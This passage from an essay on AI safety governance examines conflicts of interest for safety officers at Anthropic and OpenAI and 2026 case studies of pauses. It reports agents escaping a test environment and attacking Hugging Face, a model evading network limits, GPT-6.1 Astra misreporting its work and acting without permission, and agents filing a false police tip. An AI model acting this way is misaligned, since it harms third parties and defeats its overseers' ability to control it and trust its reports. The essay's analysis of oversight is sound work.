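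Kaplan's standing with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a third advantage. The two founded the company with five others. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an entity called Founder LLC was to receive 50.1% of the voting power when Anthropic listed its shares, and each founder would have one vote on how to use it. Amodei would find it much harder to ignore Kaplan than to ignore a recently hired manager.

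Critics answer that people are poor judges of their own work, and the threshold for automating AI research is a good example. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The research Kaplan guides therefore leads towards the threshold that triggers the policy's strictest promises.

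In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition of this threshold to clarify that a model would not cross it if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. The company reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress does not suggest. That may be right, but the chief executive and the RSO propose such changes, so the RSO, a head of research, helped decide how much his own field could speed up before stricter rules applied. The board had to approve the change and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

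Release dates create a more ordinary pressure. Suppose the safety team wants three more weeks of tests, which need the same computers as the next training run. If safety and research have separate leaders, they will argue and the chief executive will hear both sides, whereas one person leading both will weigh the options privately, and nobody above her will learn of the disagreement. Time for testing may also get scarcer. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

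The companies' arguments mostly support putting safety staff close to research. They don't show that a research leader should also give the final approval, which needs some distance from the work. A company could keep its testers inside the research division and have someone other than the research leader give the final approval. Anthropic moved slightly in this direction in 2024, when it was hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the daily work, according to AI Productivity. But version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention that post, so it gives the holder no independent say.

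### What founders and safety leaders own

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the filing made its founders' holdings public. Kaplan had about 242.4 million shares, including some options and unvested stock, and was to sell 3.4 million in the offering. At the offer price of $83, those 3.4 million shares were worth about $280 million before fees. The price closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which made his remaining 239 million or so shares worth roughly $23 billion.

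Each of the seven founders has pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropic causes, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. If Kaplan honors the pledge, he will keep about $4.6 billion of his holding for himself. The pledge reduces his personal interest in the share price, though perhaps by less than 80%, because a founder who wants to fund malaria research, for example, still has a reason to want the shares to rise and can regard that reason as unselfish.

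Much less is public about OpenAI. The company offered its head of preparedness equity as well as a salary, but doesn't appear to have disclosed how much equity any of its safety leaders hold. A stock market listing would probably reveal the largest holdings, but Asianet Newsable, in *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, doesn't expect one before 2027.

### What it costs to say no

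In a hypothetical example, a safety officer holds $50 million in her company's shares. She thinks a new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would make the shares worthless, and that a two-month delay would remove the danger. Announcing the delay would cut the share price by 2%.

| | She keeps all her shares | She sells $40 million of shares soon after the planned launch |
|---|---|---|
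| Her loss if she delays | $1 million | $1 million |
| Her expected loss if she approves | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of catastrophe at which the two are equal | 2% | 10% |

Rejecting the launch costs her $1 million, almost two years of the top salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. Approving it costs her 1% of whatever she still owns when the catastrophe happens. She is financially better off approving in both columns, but the gap is wider if she is about to sell, because she would collect most of her money before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous. In that case, she would be better off financially approving the launch unless the risk were above 10%.

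The first column probably overstates what a delay costs an officer who has no plans to sell her shares soon. If the price falls but recovers once the model is released, she loses money only if she sells during the dip. Her plans to sell may therefore matter more than the size of her holding.

A stock market listing makes this conflict of interest worse because investors can now react to a delayed model within minutes. In 2025, Anthropic let staff with at least two years at the company sell back up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The company paid the price set in a funding round that March, so delaying a model during the buyback would hardly have changed what anyone received.

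For Kaplan, a 2% fall would mean about $460 million on paper, or $93 million on the part he hasn't pledged. These sums are large, but they may influence him less than $1 million would influence the hypothetical officer, because neither would change how Kaplan lives. The share price also moves by more than 2% for many other reasons. On the first day of trading, it opened at $111.50 and fell 13% by the close, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

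### Would a catastrophe ruin the shareholders too?

An officer with shares also has a financial reason to prevent disasters, and so may be more careful than one without. Anthropic told investors that its business could be damaged by a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

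The argument works for large risks. The officer in the example would expect to lose money by approving a model with a 5% chance of catastrophe, provided she kept her shares. But her loss can't exceed $50 million, however many people the model harms. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a 1% chance of it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, yet she would still expect to profit from the launch. Most people in her position would care far more about the deaths than the money, but the money could make her slightly more willing to believe a colleague who puts the risk at 0.1%.

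Anthropic's warning about other companies' accidents also weakens the argument. If a rival's careless release could wipe out the value of a safety executive's shares anyway, refusing her own company's release protects them less.

The financial crisis offers evidence on whether large shareholdings make executives careful. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders', and some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis and lost huge sums, which suggests that they had misjudged the risk despite their holdings.

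Some executives had also taken out large sums before their banks collapsed in 2008. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. The executives lost heavily on the shares they still held, but many remained rich.

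On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and releases, and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He has also listed choices that cost the company money, including strict filters on biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. The list is decent evidence that rich founders sometimes accept losses, but it can't show how they would act if a delay threatened the company's position as a leader.

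### Stricter rules for reviewers than for the officer

Anthropic's own policy addresses the danger of financial interests only for outsiders. External reviewers may not have a stake in the company, and neither may their organization or anyone above them in its reporting line. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with it and similar companies.

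The governance section sets no such rule for the RSO, so Anthropic applies its strictest standard to people who comment on a Risk Report and none to the officer who approves it. A practical reason is that AI companies usually pay senior staff partly in shares, so banning the RSO from owning any would exclude almost everyone who now works there. But Anthropic could have chosen a milder measure, such as publishing the officer's planned share sales or forbidding sales around a major launch.

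External review could compensate for the Responsible Scaling Officer's conflict of interest if it happened regularly, though the reviewers can't block a release. The policy requires external review only in a narrow case, but since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Equity can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that banned them from criticizing the company, potentially for life, and from revealing that the ban existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to give up was about 85% of his family's wealth.

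Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed the agreements had allowed it. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

The threat could deter criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out. A safety executive who can only advise has few sources of influence, and one of them is to resign and explain why after the chief executive rejects her advice. Under the old agreements, doing so might have cost her most of what she had earned.

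Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. If an agreement includes such a clause, the employee may still reveal that it exists. This protects a Responsible Scaling Officer who resigns in protest, but she may still hesitate to speak if she owns shares, because her warning could lower their value.

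### Remedies from finance

Deferred pay addresses the second column of the example. UK banks must hold back part of their senior managers' bonuses for several years, and can reduce or reclaim them if serious problems emerge. An AI company could bar its safety officer from selling shares for three years after a launch she approved. She would then ignore a temporary dip in the share price, but could still lose money if the model proved dangerous. But deferral leaves the first column unchanged, and the bank chief executives who kept their shares were no better at foreseeing the crisis.

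Fixed pay goes further, because an officer with a cash salary and no shares loses nothing directly when the share price falls. EU banking rules similarly require that the pay of risk and compliance staff not depend on the performance of the business areas they oversee. The salary would have to be high. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with better-paid risk officers had lower tail risk, but they measured the amount of pay, not whether it came in shares. Fixed pay also couldn't solve the problem for Kaplan, whose shares come from founding the company.

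Recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision, works best when conflicts are rare. Regulators fined Jes Staley of Barclays partly because he should have stayed out of a single matter that concerned him. A founder who stepped aside whenever his shares were at stake would never approve a Risk Report. A narrower rule is more practical for research duties. An RSO who directed a model's training could let a deputy judge the model, though Anthropic's policy would first have to create the position of deputy.

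A second signatory helps only if that person's interests are different. Anthropic already requires the chief executive's approval as well as the RSO's, but Amodei kept about 237 million shares and Kaplan about 239 million, so a fall in the price would cost them almost the same amount. A signatory chosen by the LTBT would help more, because its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake. Ordinary directors would be a weaker check because they own shares, though far fewer than the founders. Reed Hastings and Christopher Liddell each had shares worth less than $1 million at the first day's closing price, and Vas Narasimhan had about $17 million worth.

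Allowing only the board to remove the officer protects her from a chief executive who wants a more obliging replacement. Facebook's 2019 settlement gave its compliance officers this protection by letting only an independent committee of directors remove them. The bank studies offer some indirect support. Banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the crisis, but the studies didn't test removal rules.

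Kaplan probably needs this protection less than anyone, since he is a founder with a vote in Founder LLC. An outsider on a fixed salary would need it badly. If Anthropic appointed one without changing who can dismiss the RSO, the officer would have no financial reason to approve a bad release, but Amodei might be able to replace them immediately.

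## Whether a named officer has changed what AI companies do

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work for safety reasons, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release within weeks. These decisions are the best cases so far for judging whether a safety executive changes what a company does. The public record neither shows nor rules out that a safety executive caused any of them.

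### What would count as evidence

A convincing case would have three features:

1. The company made a decision that went against its commercial interest.
2. A record, such as a dated written objection, shows that the officer caused it.
3. A comparable company without such an officer faced a similar choice and decided otherwise.

A company may cancel a launch after its safety officer objects, but for other reasons. If the model also kept crashing, the company would probably have canceled it anyway. If the chief executive had decided to cancel before he read the objection, the officer merely agreed with him. If every rival canceled a similar launch that month because regulators were threatening to sue, the officer's objection didn't cause the cancellation.

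When no comparable company exists, a vacancy can partly replace it, because outsiders can compare the same company's conduct with and without the officer.

An officer could do excellent work without leaving public evidence that it changed what the company did, since companies rarely publish the advice their executives receive. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025 were costly and needed Jared Kaplan's approval, but nothing published shows that he changed the outcome.

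### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It let each type of work resume only after checking it. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

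OpenAI wrote that these steps came with "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. But it also had selfish reasons to stop, since a second attack could have brought lawsuits and frightened investors before the company sold shares to the public. The pauses therefore went against OpenAI's short-term interest, but perhaps not its long-term interest.

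Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the pauses, and neither is a safety executive. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Pachocki described the new monitoring to reporters, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman had told a podcast audience on 28 July that OpenAI might need to pace development, Forkast reported, so he was at least considering a slowdown before the company announced one.

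The White House does not appear to have forced the delay. An official there said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans for Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Public and press pressure was harder to avoid because the attack was already widely known.

Dylan Scandinaro was probably still head of preparedness when OpenAI halted its riskiest work after the attack, and he could have recommended the halt. But OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until 28 August, after he had left the role. It evidently didn't need a head of preparedness to remain cautious, at least so soon after the attack.

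On September 20, a model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. An executive with the authority to give that order could limit the damage from a dangerous run, but it is unclear who at OpenAI has that authority.

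### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is the strongest candidate for a case where an officer influenced a company's decision, because Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the reasons.

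Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was better than its predecessor at completing demanding tasks without help. But Jain said it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. For example, a model like this, if asked to tidy a company's files, might delete some and report that it had only moved them.

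Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up whenever it meets an obstacle. The model OpenAI rejected, GPT-6.1 Astra, had improved on what the company calls "laziness", so many customers would have found it more useful in some respects.

The decision had a commercial cost. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. OpenAI announced the cancellation one day before its developer conference, where it has often presented new products. However, it had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and said that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. GPT-6 Astra had also been on the market for less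 than a month. Businesses might have refused to trust an agent that misreported its work, so some of the safety problems were also product problems.

Press accounts attribute the decision to "the company", and Jain's interviews are consistent with three possibilities. Altman could have delegated the decision to her, as OpenAI's framework allows. He could also have decided by himself and asked her to explain it. The most ordinary possibility is that Jain recommended against release and Altman agreed.

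Several other people and events could have had the same effect. Altman had publicly endorsed a slower pace of development earlier that month. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, on 9 September. The critical website *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that his appointment may have been a public relations move, but a director who knows AI safety could also have made a risky launch harder to defend.

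The test results probably influenced the decision, since OpenAI had intended to launch within days or weeks, then changed its plan and cited specific failures in testing. If so, the safety staff's work mattered, whether or not Jain had any say. A company could get the same benefit without an accountable officer if it had good testers and a chief executive who read their reports. An officer would matter most when the chief executive has read the reports and still wants to launch, and there is no sign that this happened here.

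OpenAI later described its procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. The company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves open whether either group considered GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more written authority than anyone in a safety post at OpenAI. Yet in mid-August Anthropic appeared to be the less cautious of the two companies, a contrast Axios called "a bit of a script flip". On 14 August Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

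That document was probably one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. If so, Dario Amodei and the RSO had to approve it jointly, and the RSO used his power to let work continue. He may have been right, since Anthropic's safeguards may have been better than OpenAI's, and OpenAI was responding to a larger incident. But this is the opposite of what we would expect if a stronger officer simply led to more pauses.

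The contrast was smaller than it seemed at the time, because on 31 August Anthropic announced that, after incidents of its own, it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It isn't clear who ordered this, or whether a temporary halt counts as a "relevant" decision that needs the RSO's approval. Even if it does, the public would see only a joint decision by the RSO and Amodei. The incidents and an approaching share sale also gave Anthropic reasons to be careful that were unrelated to the post.

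Government pressure increased in the autumn. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The Los Angeles Times reported that the White House responded that reporting and fixing such incidents was "not optional". A company that reports its agents' misconduct under this pressure may be responding to its safety officer, its lawyers or the government.

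Much less is known about how Meta and Google have handled similar breaches. OpenAI's spokesperson claims that every major AI lab has identified the problem of agents acting against instructions. When the Associated Press asked about safety, Google pointed to a post in which Sundar Pichai said the company does appropriate testing. Meta pointed to its updated standards for advanced models and its efforts to refine the board's governance. Neither answer describes a particular breach or who responded to it.

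This gap is a problem for the test because Google's framework names no accountable individual and Meta isn't known to have a comparable officer. If both companies had kept training through incidents as serious as OpenAI's, that would be some evidence that officers matter, whereas pausing just as quickly would suggest that any large developer pauses after a serious incident, with or without such an officer.

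### Companies that had an officer and still fell short

If naming an officer were enough to make a company careful, companies that have one should rarely miss their commitments.

OpenAI's head of preparedness had held the post for about five months when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has since acknowledged a gap in its safeguards. It had concentrated its monitoring on training and internal use of its most advanced models, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

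California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies and that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

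Even if California proves its case, we wouldn't know whether Scandinaro had failed. He might have warned about the test environment and been overruled, or nobody might have told him about the earlier escapes. Hospitals with infection control specialists still have infections, but that doesn't mean the specialists are useless. The attack does show that having a safety executive was not enough to prevent it.

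OpenAI also missed its own deadline for writing a safeguards standard for Critical models, and released its first such model, GPT-6 Astra, before the standard was finished. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the model went on sale, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". A head of preparedness had been in post for about half of 2026 and could have pressed for the standard earlier. He may have done so without success.

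In another case, Altman himself pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Mowshowitz, who had criticized Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the program "does not meet Altman's commitment" (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

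Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

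Anthropic seems to have come closer to meeting its own version of the pledge. It agreed to give staff from METR, one of the same four evaluators, "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, except on a few subjects such as its model designs, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. This comparison favors the company with the stronger officer, but Amodei had proposed the idea and would have been embarrassed to abandon it, and there is no public evidence that the RSO negotiated the terms.

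Anthropic also missed commitments four times in the policy's first year, all while Sam McCandlish was RSO. These lapses were smaller than the failures California alleges at OpenAI, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. A higher count of lapses may only mean that a company looks harder for them, as with security breaches.

### What outside ratings can show

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known ratings of AI companies' safety practices. In the winter 2025 edition, the institute covered eight companies and concluded that their practices fell short of their public commitments, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

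For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. The best grade in that area was a B, which probably went to Anthropic, the leader overall. The other companies got a C, a C−, a D+, a D− and four Fs. The average was 0.97 on the index's numerical scale, or roughly a D.

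In the experts' judgment, accountability is therefore weak across the industry. The grades can't show whether a named officer improves accountability. Among the nine companies, only Anthropic is known to have an officer who must approve risk decisions jointly with the chief executive. Anthropic also differs from the others in its founders, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and much else, so its good grade could have many causes.

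The evidence behind the grades is also uneven. The experts used public documents and information from the companies, and Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A company that doesn't disclose a good internal process may score worse than one that describes a mediocre process well. Raters may also give companies credit just for having a safety executive, as with sustainability chiefs.

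xAI shows how hard it would be to draw conclusions from changes in the rankings. It fell three places to seventh in the edition that followed the departure of Jimmy Ba, its most senior safety leader. That looks like evidence that losing a leader harms safety, but the Grok image scandal happened in the same period, and several other safety staff had also left. Meta rose two places to fourth without any known appointment of a safety officer, although it had published a new framework in April.

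A good rating also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its strongest promises. The index's reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI paused several times in the three months after that criticism. The index came out in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, so its grades don't reflect how any company behaved afterwards.

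*OpenAI Report Card* is more critical of the company's board, objecting that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company they are supposed to control. This is a conflict of interest, but the site is an advocacy project, and it examines who sits on the board rather than what the directors told Altman about any launch.

### What the cases have in common

| Decision in 2026 | Who explained it | Who decided | Outside pressure | The safety executive's part |
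|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in July and August | Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki | No individual named | Publicity about the Hugging Face attack | Unknown; the head of preparedness left the post around the end of July |
| OpenAI's 11-day halt from 20 September | The company | Not established | California's investigation | Unknown |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain | "The company" | California's investigation and calls for a slower pace | Gave the reasons; her advice is not public |
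| Anthropic's halts, announced on 31 August | The company | Not established | Its own incidents and an approaching share sale | Unknown; the RSO approves "relevant" decisions |
| Meta's and Google's responses to breaches | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

All the confirmed pauses, at OpenAI and Anthropic, came after the companies' agents had visibly done something wrong. A chief executive with no safety officer might well have slowed down then too. An officer's influence would be easier to see if a company had stopped before anything went wrong, while its leaders still wanted to continue.

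OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, based on internal tests, comes closest to that situation. It is also the only one of these decisions that a safety executive explained in public. Anthropic's officer, by contrast, has a formal share in some decisions but hasn't been the company's main spokesperson on its halts.

Outside evaluators probably won't fill the gap in the record soon. Apollo Research, one of the four organizations working inside OpenAI, will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that Jain had talked Altman out of a launch, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report the refusal, but readers would still not know who made the decision.
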